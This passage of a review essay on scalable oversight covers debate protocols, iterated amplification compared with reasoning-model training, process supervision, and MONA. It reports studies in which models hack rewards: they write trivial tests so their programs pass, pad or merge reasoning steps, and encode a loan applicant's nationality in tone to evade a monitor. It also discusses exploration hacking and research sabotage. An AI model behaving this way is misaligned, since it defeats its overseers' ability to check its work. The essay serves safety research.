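Bob's reply must not need much more computation than Alice's strategy, or the old problem would return. The result meets this requirement well only when Alice uses few subclaims per round. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct him, because each step requires the correct answers.

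### Stable arguments

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims cannot have a large effect on its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the condition is:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a claim about a drug rests on a majority of 99 studies, and 66 of them support it. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most about 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is about 4. If the conclusion instead requires all 99 subclaims to be true, ρ is 99, and a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong 99% of the time. Mathematical proofs usually have this second structure.

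The theorem requires stability only so that honest arguments win. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects her case, which makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

This limits how much of the 2020 problem the protocol solves. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) about their work, left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment but wrote that the protocol does not solve the original examples. The difficulty had always been to accept honest fragile arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and a protocol can be safe by rejecting both. The objection seems right, though a safe protocol that still accepts a useful class of arguments is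 progress.

Irving added in the same discussion that Alice and Bob need similar knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model would have. If Alice is much stronger, she may know where a flaw lies and steer the debate away from it. The guarantee therefore allows a large gap between the debaters and the human, but not between the debaters themselves.

The theorem also needed correction. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main result. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the error.

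### A better protocol and a limit on all such protocols

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, and Alice loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

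Bob can pick a subclaim at random, without working out which one is false. If 66 of 99 studies are in Alice's favour and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 are false, so a random pick among them finds one about a quarter of the time. Over d levels, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, and about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of exposing the false answer. Checking every final claim would take about 9.5 billion human judgements.

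The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each player's best strategy, whatever the other player does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which makes the equilibrium harder to reach through training.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but cannot inspect how they reach their answers. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements. For fragile arguments, this largely confirms Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that people can trust only arguments in which random checks would reveal a flaw. Li and colleagues suggest that further progress may require relaxing the black-box assumption.

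None of these theorems shows that models will learn the winning strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, treats the judge's standards as something the debaters must discover. In one constructed example, a critic trained to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to object, because it might always be facing an unbeatable argument. The proposer can then settle on a wrong answer and never learn that it is wrong. Penalising the critic only for debates it could have won fixes this example. In another example, competing debaters trained with the improved objective can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Both examples are artificial, but they show that a protocol can have an honest equilibrium that seemingly sensible training fails to reach.

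### An implementation with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first full test of the protocol. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final claim in place of a human.

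Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator trained after every iteration to match its probabilities to the larger models' verdicts, while the prover trained with reinforcement learning after every fifth. This schedule lets Bob, the estimator, adapt to Alice, the prover, before she changes again, as recommended in the theory. But training Bob to match verdicts departs from the protocol, which rewards him with the opposite of Alice's payoff.

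| What the theorem requires | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are as good as the truth from Alice's point of view | Accuracy stayed around 60%, with no steady improvement |
| Alice plays well against Bob | Her average reward stayed negative or near zero, and she barely changed from the original model |
| Alice divides claims into subclaims that settle them | Subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support |
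| The final verdict is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly improve either. The largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a product of scale. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning may be unable to find a good equilibrium. The learnability results make this plausible, but the experiment provides little evidence for it. The prover received only about 20 updates in 100 iterations, so its lack of change is unsurprising. Models that cannot write relevant subclaims would fail even if the protocol suited more capable models. Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger model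 in debates with an ordinary judge, and it learned to exploit its opponent's weaknesses.

Guan and Hou acknowledge many of these limits. They used shallow debates, had no measure of obfuscation, and saw learning fail even without a deliberately dishonest prover. Their results therefore aren't evidence against the theorem, which doesn't apply when its assumptions fail, and they don't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. The results do show that giving two models the roles and rewards of prover and estimator is not enough for the guarantee to hold. Guan and Hou recommend checking the final verdicts, the subclaims and the estimator's accuracy separately before training the players together, which would make a later failure much easier to interpret.

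### From a theorem to a safe system

Even if a developer implemented debate successfully, correct answers in the game would be far from enough to show that the system behaves safely in the world. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues set out what else the developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

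| Further premise | Why the theorem does not supply it | Evidence or safeguard in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached the honest equilibrium | A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking | Evidence that no highly rewarded strategy remains untried; no robust method exists yet |
| Human judgements contain few systematic errors | The theorem treats them as correct | Trial debates with known answers, which may not carry over to other subjects |
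| Research questions have stable arguments | The theorem assumes stability | None yet |
| The model stays honest after training | Its situation changes, or it may have behaved well only during training | Debate training that continues while the model is in use |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | The theorem limits how often the model errs, not how much harm an error does | An isolated data centre, regular resets and repeated debates about each finished paper |

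The last premise depends on a calculation. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and 0.5% of them are bad, it takes about five bad actions. If effective sabotage would require 20, then effective sabotage is very unlikely, even if every error does as much harm as possible. But the argument fails if the agent can coordinate across resets, or if a single error could be catastrophic.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they identify exploration hacking as a major gap. Their sketch still helps in judging partial results because it shows which premise an experiment bears on. For example, an experiment showing that a judge is more accurate provides little evidence about whether a model is holding back during training.

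*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a finished system at deployment, whereas safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the model and includes continued training after deployment.

### Honest answers and human intentions

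In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, rejects the argument that a truthful AI would solve alignment because anyone could ask it what the right thing to do is. Michael thinks it is defensible to claim that good oversight would lead a model to the conclusions a careful and dedicated person would reach. In Michael's view, the argument replaces this with the much stronger claim that the model would know what a particular user wants, which doesn't follow because nobody has a reliable way to supervise that.

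Michael describes two gaps. The first is that people's instructions often fail to express what they want, and an outside judge sees only the instructions. Letting users judge the debates themselves would help, but users have different values, so the debaters would need to know which arguments matter to each of them. The second gap, which would remain even if users were the judges, is that what people think they want may not be what they would want after reflection, and an AI could manipulate them into approving something they would otherwise reject. An ideal judge would be a wiser version of the user, who is not available to give feedback.

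Barnes and Christiano's case for honesty doesn't depend on the AI knowing what is right. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should reveal them, so that people can reject plans whose consequences they dislike. This would prevent many harms, but it does not close Michael's second gap, because people would still have to recognise which consequences they dislike.

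Buhl and colleagues largely avoid this issue by limiting their agent to research questions that involve no value judgements. They list how to get from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

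## Reasoning models as a form of amplification

In debate, an opponent gives a model a reason to be honest. In iterated amplification, copies of a model cooperate, and the safety argument depends on the person who divides up their work and combines the results. Several people have noticed that reasoning models resemble amplification, since they also spend extra computation on a problem and their developers then train on the output. At least one company presents such a loop as an alignment method.

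### How the loop works

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person asks one copy of the model how useful each design would be, another what it would cost, and another what could go wrong. The person then weighs the replies, which involves value judgements such as how much risk to accept. A new model learns to predict the final answer, and the person works with copies of that model in the next round. In symbols:

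next model = Distill(Amplify(person, current model))

In the Amplify step, a person works with copies of the model, and in the Distill step, one fast model is trained to imitate their slow collaboration. A commenter on Cotra's outline, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calculated that if the first model is useless and the person always works with two copies, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2^n − 1 people. That is one person after the first round, three after the second and 1,023 after the tenth.

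One of the toy experiments from 2018 shows the same growth. A rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model must compute where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find the result of 12 applications, the expert asks the model for the result of six, then where six more would lead. The expert can work out two or three applications by looking up single moves. Once the model has learned those, the expert can use it to work out four to seven applications, then eight to 15, and so on.

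A second model learned to imitate how the expert divided questions and combined replies, so the expert had to handle only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task. Training on correct answers, by comparison, took tens of millions of examples. However, the finished model learns to match the answers and may reach them by a completely different method from the expert's.

### The premises of the safety argument

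Cotra's outline lists three conditions that seem necessary for the method to work, though probably not sufficient.

| Premise | Content | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A person working with aligned copies forms an aligned system | Harmless replies add up to a harmful plan, or the copies manipulate the person |
| Imitation | A model trained to reproduce that system's behaviour is aligned too | Training introduces new goals or loses part of what the person values |
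| Reach | Some people can extend their abilities without limit by delegating to such copies | Some problems cannot be divided into easier ones |

If the reach premise fails, the models are less capable but no less safe. The safety argument depends on the amplification and imitation premises holding in every round. Suppose, for illustration, that each amplification or imitation step has an independent 99% chance of keeping the system aligned. Ten rounds contain 20 steps, so the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. After fifty rounds, or 100 steps, it is about 37%.

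Hubinger describes a version in which the person and the copies also inspect the model in training, as a safeguard, each time its target changes. Together they should be more capable than the model they inspect, so it should have difficulty deceiving them.

An early critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, mainly challenges the amplification premise. It disputes that "preserving alignment" is a meaningful idea and warns that powerful agents inside the system might manipulate it. The first objection is serious because a model that schedules meetings exactly as its user would may have no settled disposition about how to run a large organisation, leaving nothing definite for the next round to preserve.

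The safety argument is also stronger for imitation than for other kinds of training. The commenter who calculated the size of the imitated group thought the method was safe if the new model imitates the amplified system, but unsafe if the new model is trained to maximise a reward from that system. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need such a reward. A method that uses reinforcement learning can therefore still fit the proposal, as long as the reward comes from the person and the copies.

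### What reasoning models do

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often a long one, before it answers. OpenAI trained its o1 models to do this with reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term inference-time scaling for the ability to improve results by using more computation on each response, through longer reasoning or several attempts.

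In a typical form of RLVR, the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including any mistakes or odd habits that happened not to spoil the answer. Developers can also use the successful attempts as examples for a later model. Willison (2025) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, an outside observer, who thinks producing such examples is much of the point of a model like o1. On this view, once o1 reaches the right answer, developers can cut out the dead ends and train its successor on the clean version.

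Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time. At least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), and an automatic check can pick out the correct one. In *AI Cannibalism*, Gwern describes training on the best of n attempts as teaching a model to be as smart as a group of n copies of itself. This is recognisably amplification followed by distillation. But the improvement depends on the check, because choosing one of the ten attempts at random would succeed 20% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

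| Component | Iterated amplification | Reasoning model trained with RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Several copies answer subquestions | One model reasons at length or makes several attempts |
| Distillation | The next model learns to give the amplified answer directly | The model, or its successor, learns from successful attempts |
| Division of the problem | A person decides, or a model trained to imitate that person | The model divides it in any way that earns reward |
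| Standard for a good answer | The person's judgement in combining the replies | A check against the known answer |
| Intended tasks | Tasks that nobody can check | Tasks that a program can check |

Reasoning models and amplification both use extra computation and distillation, which explain why performance improves. They differ in the human's role, and the safety argument depends on that role.

Christiano and colleagues drew this distinction in 2018. They described amplification as very similar to Expert Iteration, the approach behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a search finds better moves and a network learns to predict them. The key difference, they wrote, was that Expert Iteration has an external objective, such as winning the game, and amplification does not. By that standard, RLVR is much closer to AlphaZero than to amplification, and is a degenerate implementation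 of amplification however well it works.

RLVR also depends on good reward signals, which amplification was meant to do without. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, point out that these signals become harder to construct as models become more capable. They study RLVR with little data, noisy rewards or substitute rewards that need no correct answers. None of the substitute rewards involves a person who divides the problem.

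A defender of the comparison could reply that the model learned to reason from text written by people, so it divides problems in a partly human way even if nobody approves each step. This is a reasonable argument for some credit, but its strength depends on how much of this human approach remains after reinforcement learning.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The comparison is older than o1. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) describes having a model reason about questions and then training it on its own conclusions. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter pointed out that if a language model simulates a person, this resembles asking simulated people to think about a problem and training a new model on what they conclude. The commenter offered this as an analogy, not as confirmation of the safety argument, and added that sceptics of amplification could now look for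 failures, such as abilities that stop improving or amplified systems that turn out to be misaligned. Another participant welcomed the method because the model improves through data in human language, which people can read.

*o1 is a bad idea* (Demski, 2024) is much less hopeful and does not mention amplification. Demski argues that when GPT-4 reasons step by step, its answers improve mostly because of the reasoning people can see, since nobody trained it to prompt itself cleverly. The training of o1 rewards any pattern that improves the answer, including patterns people cannot read. In the comments, Demski calls human imitation a relatively safe training target and worries that the industry is moving away from it. He adds that progress in language models favours Christiano's side in some debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk. That judgement is about language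 models such as GPT-4 and does not credit o1 to amplification.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* draws a similar line. It accepts systems that combine many calls to a language model, because each call goes to a model built only to produce a good next word. It objects to making the underlying model more capable through open-ended reinforcement learning. This is close to the amplification premise, except that imitation of human text replaces a person's supervision.

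Others see more promise in reasoning models. Some who replied to Demski thought that reasoning out loud could make models safer, as long as the text keeps reflecting how the model reaches its answers. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, describes chains of thought as a new opportunity for alignment because developers can build their policies for the model's behaviour into the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. If so, outcome rewards are less indiscriminate than Demski fears, although a model can still reason correctly towards a goal that no person would endorse.

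In 2025 the phrase "iterated distillation and amplification" also came to mean a way of increasing capability. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests that developers could let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat. The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go this way. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, far above any human player, and 3,055 without search, roughly the level of a human professional. Ord thought it "not at all clear" that the method would work for language models, and discussed it as a possible source of rapid progress that outsiders might not see.

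Later measurements suggest that the training half of the loop takes a lot of computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare giving reasoning models more reinforcement learning with giving them more computation per answer. Reinforcement learning typically had to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computation per answer.

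*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, treats the loop as a capability breakthrough too. In the story, the loop helps create a superhuman programmer, which the developers then try to align by other means, with only partial success. The scenario also links to the 2018 amplification experiments to support its claim that self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes. A critic on a forum correctly objected that those experiments covered five narrow algorithmic tasks.

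*Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), a post by the company Deep Cogito, says that the company's language models learn through iterated distillation and amplification, which it calls "a scalable and efficient alignment strategy for general superintelligence". The amplification step uses techniques such as longer reasoning, answer checking and multiple samples, and the post doesn't mention a person who divides the problem. Its evidence is benchmark comparisons with other open models of similar size. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) adds a training signal for the thinking process and reports reasoning chains 60% shorter than those of a leading Chinese model, again alongside capability benchmarks. These results are useful, but they would be about as likely if the models had drifted away from their users' goals, so they provide little evidence about whether the method is an alignment strategy.

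One participant in a forum debate claimed that most of the evidence points to iterated distillation and amplification working, arguing that some current models are already well aligned and that each generation can help align a slightly smarter one. The participant cited an experiment in which people with AI assistance supervised a stronger model. The experiment is relevant to the amplification premise, but it covered only a single step, and the argument depends on many steps with training in between.

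Another forum commenter wondered whether the industry's reliance on RLVR suggests the opposite, that language models may not reason well enough for amplification to extend their abilities without limit. This would count against the reach premise but not the two safety premises. It is also weak evidence, since developers might prefer RLVR simply because it is cheaper wherever answers are easy to check.

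### Repeated training on a predecessor's outputs

The imitation premise could fail if a bad tendency grew a little each time one model learned from another. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained a model to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism and a general misalignment that led to harmful advice. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on this model's outputs, another fresh copy on that copy's outputs, and so on.

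Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score, in the fourth cycle or later, was at least 15 points higher than in the model they had first given the trait. When the models trained on documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 runs. It was also rare with chat responses, and repeating a run with different random seeds did not reliably reproduce it. One case of growing optimism recurred in none of ten repetitions, and one case of growing sycophancy recurred in five of ten. Most traits faded or stayed level. When a trait did grow, the model's writing usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

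The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. Here the researchers kept training the same model from cycle to cycle, using its latest outputs as the preferred responses and the original model's outputs as the rejected ones. Traits then grew reliably, and the text often remained fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original model.

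These results support one part of the imitation premise, that copying doesn't tend to magnify bad traits. If it did, growth should have appeared in far more than 4% of the document runs. The premise also requires good traits to survive, and the results are less reassuring about that, because whatever makes sycophancy fade could make honesty fade too. More data seems to help, since one trait stayed roughly constant for 20 cycles with larger datasets.

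The experiment does not settle whether the amplification premise is true. Each model learned from the ordinary outputs of a single predecessor. No person or team of copies improved those outputs, so the models did not become more capable from one generation to the next. The experiment also used small datasets, 12 test questions per trait and mostly small models.

Training reasoning models resembles the DPO exception in that reinforcement learning keeps updating the same model. But DPO in this experiment rewarded the model for moving away from its original version, whereas RLVR rewards correct answers. A trait should therefore grow under RLVR mainly if it helps the model pass the check on its answers, as reward hacking does when that check has flaws.

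Other studies give conflicting results on whether training for reasoning damages a model's existing safety behaviour. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five benchmarks designed to provoke harmful responses. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that after harmless training on maths or code, reasoning models sometimes use their reasoning to justify fulfilling harmful requests.

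Both results concern requests that people can recognise as harmful, whereas amplification was meant to keep a model to human goals on tasks that nobody can evaluate. To test whether it does, people would have to break realistic questions into smaller ones over many rounds, with a new model trained after each round. The experimenters would need to know the correct answers and withhold them from everyone taking part.

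## Rewarding each reasoning step: process supervision

When training rewards only the final answer, as in RLVR, a model may reach that answer by any route. Process supervision instead gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. As a safety method, it is meant to keep a model from learning to get results in ways that people would reject. In the best-known experiment, however, researchers measured how well step-by-step feedback helps pick out correct answers.

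### Two ways to grade a solution

Suppose someone buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. A model writes that the pens cost £14, and that £20 minus £14 leaves £8 in change. Both steps are wrong, since four pens cost £12 and £20 minus £14 is £6, but the errors cancel out to give the correct answer, £8. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so this solution gets the full reward, and training makes both errors more likely. Under process supervision, a grader marks the first step as wrong.

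Real models also reach right answers through bad steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly calculated that he uses 12 masks every two days, but wrote in its working that "there are 2 days in a day".

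### The safety argument

In mathematics, bad steps usually lead to bad answers, so both kinds of feedback push a model in much the same direction. Elsewhere, a bad step may be the easiest way to a good result. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly. If its reward is total user satisfaction, it gains by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If each action's reward is instead a person's evaluation of that action, the action earns nothing extra for changing users' preferences later. The assistant might still influence people, but training would not select for it.

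More generally, a model that earns reward only for steps a person endorses has no incentive to pursue results by means the person would reject. This holds only if the person judges each step before seeing its outcome and the credit for a step excludes rewards that arrive later. Otherwise, training can reward a step that disables a later check, even if a person grades every step.

The grader must also understand the steps, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that amplification or debate could help. They add that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. In 2022 they listed the argument about incentives among the reasons for process supervision that still needed empirical testing.

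### Early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters on school math word problems from GSM8K. One version learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the solutions contain every step. Another saw only five worked examples and then learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer.

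For each question, the model wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right. A step-level reward model is trained on people's marks to predict whether the steps so far are correct. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check how many solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step.

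| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
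| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the step-level model | Step-level reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of supervision look almost equally good when judged by final answers. They differ much more in the last column, which is closer to the safety property because it counts correct answers that the model reached through reasoning people reject.

Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more often with people's marks on the steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and caution that this may not hold outside mathematics.

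In the last row, the model was trained against the step-level scores. It proposed 96 versions of each step, the reward model picked the best, and the model learned to imitate the resulting solutions. The share of correct answers with a wrong step hardly changed. This result is favourable, but the pressure was mild because training lasted at most five rounds and bad steps rarely help in mathematics. The measurement is also rough, since the 3.8% would be 0.5% if both raters had to agree on an error and 7.1% if one rater's objection were enough.

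Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used much more feedback, a version of GPT-4 and the harder competition problems of MATH. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The training set contained about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. The resulting step-level model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates:

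score of a solution = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a solution has ten steps, each rated 98% likely to be correct, its score is about 0.82. If one of those ratings falls to 20%, the score drops to about 0.17, so one doubtful step can rule out a solution.

For each of 500 test problems, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions and kept the one that the step-level reward model scored highest. The chosen solution had the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. The step-level model beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for voting. Step-level feedback also did better when smaller reward models were trained on identical solutions, so differences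 in the training data do not explain its advantage.

Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also wrote that it has a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers lose by choosing a safer method, so a negative tax means the safer method also performs better. The experiment supports the claim about performance, at least in mathematics, so it is evidence that the method is competitive. They supported the claim about safety only with argument. They graded the chosen solutions automatically by their final answers, so the 78.2% does not show how many had sound steps.

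The study also left out reinforcement learning by design. The step-level model only chose among solutions, and its scores were never used to train the model that wrote them. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions does put some pressure on the scorer, because one with many blind spots would increasingly pick convincing wrong solutions as the number grew. But it is a milder test than full training, as is the best-of-n selection used to study debate.

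### Training against step scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against such training for its first well-known reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that for reasoning tasks, its developers used simple rules to check the final answer and the format. They avoided learned reward models, for outcomes or steps, because they had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or decide whether a step is correct, and they objected to the resources needed to retrain the reward model. They still considered step-level models good at ranking finished solutions, which fits the 2023 result, and wrote that their failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

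Other developers have described what the hacking looks like:

- In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average score of the steps made up 40% of the reward in one version. The model responded by writing more and more steps, and its reward rose along with their number.
- In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating the reward penalised solutions with many steps. The model learned to put everything into a single enormous step, which leaves no separate steps to grade.
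- In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step-level reward kept rising while the rate of completed tasks peaked and then fell.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search model that could earn points separately for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Its training score rose while its accuracy on new questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that rewards based on known answers are harder to hack. That is a good reason to prefer them in mathematics, but they can't be used where nobody knows the answer.

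All these failures involve a stand-in for a person's endorsement, such as a learned scorer or a list of desirable habits. They show that these stand-ins are easy to exploit, much as critics exploited judges in debate training, but not what would happen if the step scores were right.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small artificial setting. A model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which facts had determined each decision. The researchers could then score the model's stated reasons exactly, with 1 as a perfect score.

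Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on rules it had not seen. Training on the exact score raised this to an average of 0.871. The next reward gave credit for citing enough facts to explain the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three were enough. It scored 0.940 on this flawed reward, while its exact score fell to 0.667. The flawed reward did some damage in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, but the amount varied widely. Rewarding only the correct decision taught the model almost nothing about reasons, because it nearly always got the decision right, so 137 of 150 training steps had no effect.

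An AI judge did no harm in this experiment, however, so an imperfect step score is not always exploitable. The danger came from scores that over-rewarded something the model could easily do more of. Even the exact score shows only whether the model correctly described the rules' reasons, and the model may have reached its answer another way. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) warns that penalising bad reasoning during training can hide it without removing the behaviour.

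### Removing the incentive for hidden plans

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a reward that none of them would earn alone. An agent might first weaken a check and then exploit the weakness, for example. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow:

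ordinary value of an action = its immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of the action:

MONA value of an action = its immediate reward + overseer's approval

The optimisation is myopic (short-sighted) because rewards for later actions do not count towards earlier ones. The agent can still learn long plans because the overseer's approval is non-myopic, meaning that the overseer considers whether an action will be useful later. However, the agent can learn only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

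Camera Dropbox, one of the three test environments, shows the difference. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The game ends once a camera sees a box go in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then put both in the hole. If the honest route takes five moves and the dishonest route takes 15, they earn 0.95 and 1.85 points, so ordinary training favours the dishonest route. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera gets no credit for the extra point. It loses the agent 0.01 points and brings no approval, so the agent has no reason to make it.

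Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this claim. An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control future states or rewards, but it has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer about that action.

### Tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps each. The researchers gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same feedback, including rewards for individual steps, and varied only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

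| Environment | Multi-step hack | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests that are correct but too easy, then a program that passes them | Higher training reward, worse programs | Lower training reward, better programs |
| Loan applications | Hide the applicant's nationality in a summary, then use it to decide | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions do not depend on nationality |
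| Camera Dropbox | Block the camera, then score twice | Learns to block the camera | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, the model first wrote tests from the problem description, and another model checked that they were valid and correct. The first model then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training produced trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same correct output. The hacked model would have looked better on training reward alone because its programs passed these tests, but they did badly on a stronger set that the researchers had kept back.

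In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to omit the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the new version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rarely triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than was possible without information about nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but warning of "very little disposable income" for an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

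The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

These are much more severe tests of the safety property than the 2023 selection experiment. Ordinary training showed that the hacks were available and increased the reward, and in the programming task the researchers confirmed that both models tried them. If MONA had failed to remove the incentive, its agents should have learned the hacks too. The measurements were also independent of the training reward, so raising that reward could not conceal a hack.

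The results are less informative about realistic tasks. The researchers designed each environment so that a known hack needed at least two steps, and in the programming task they told the model to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. The step-level feedback came from programs and other models, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge the steps of a superhuman plan. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this stage of training, so a model that had learned to scheme elsewhere could continue to do so.

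### Approval that depends on results

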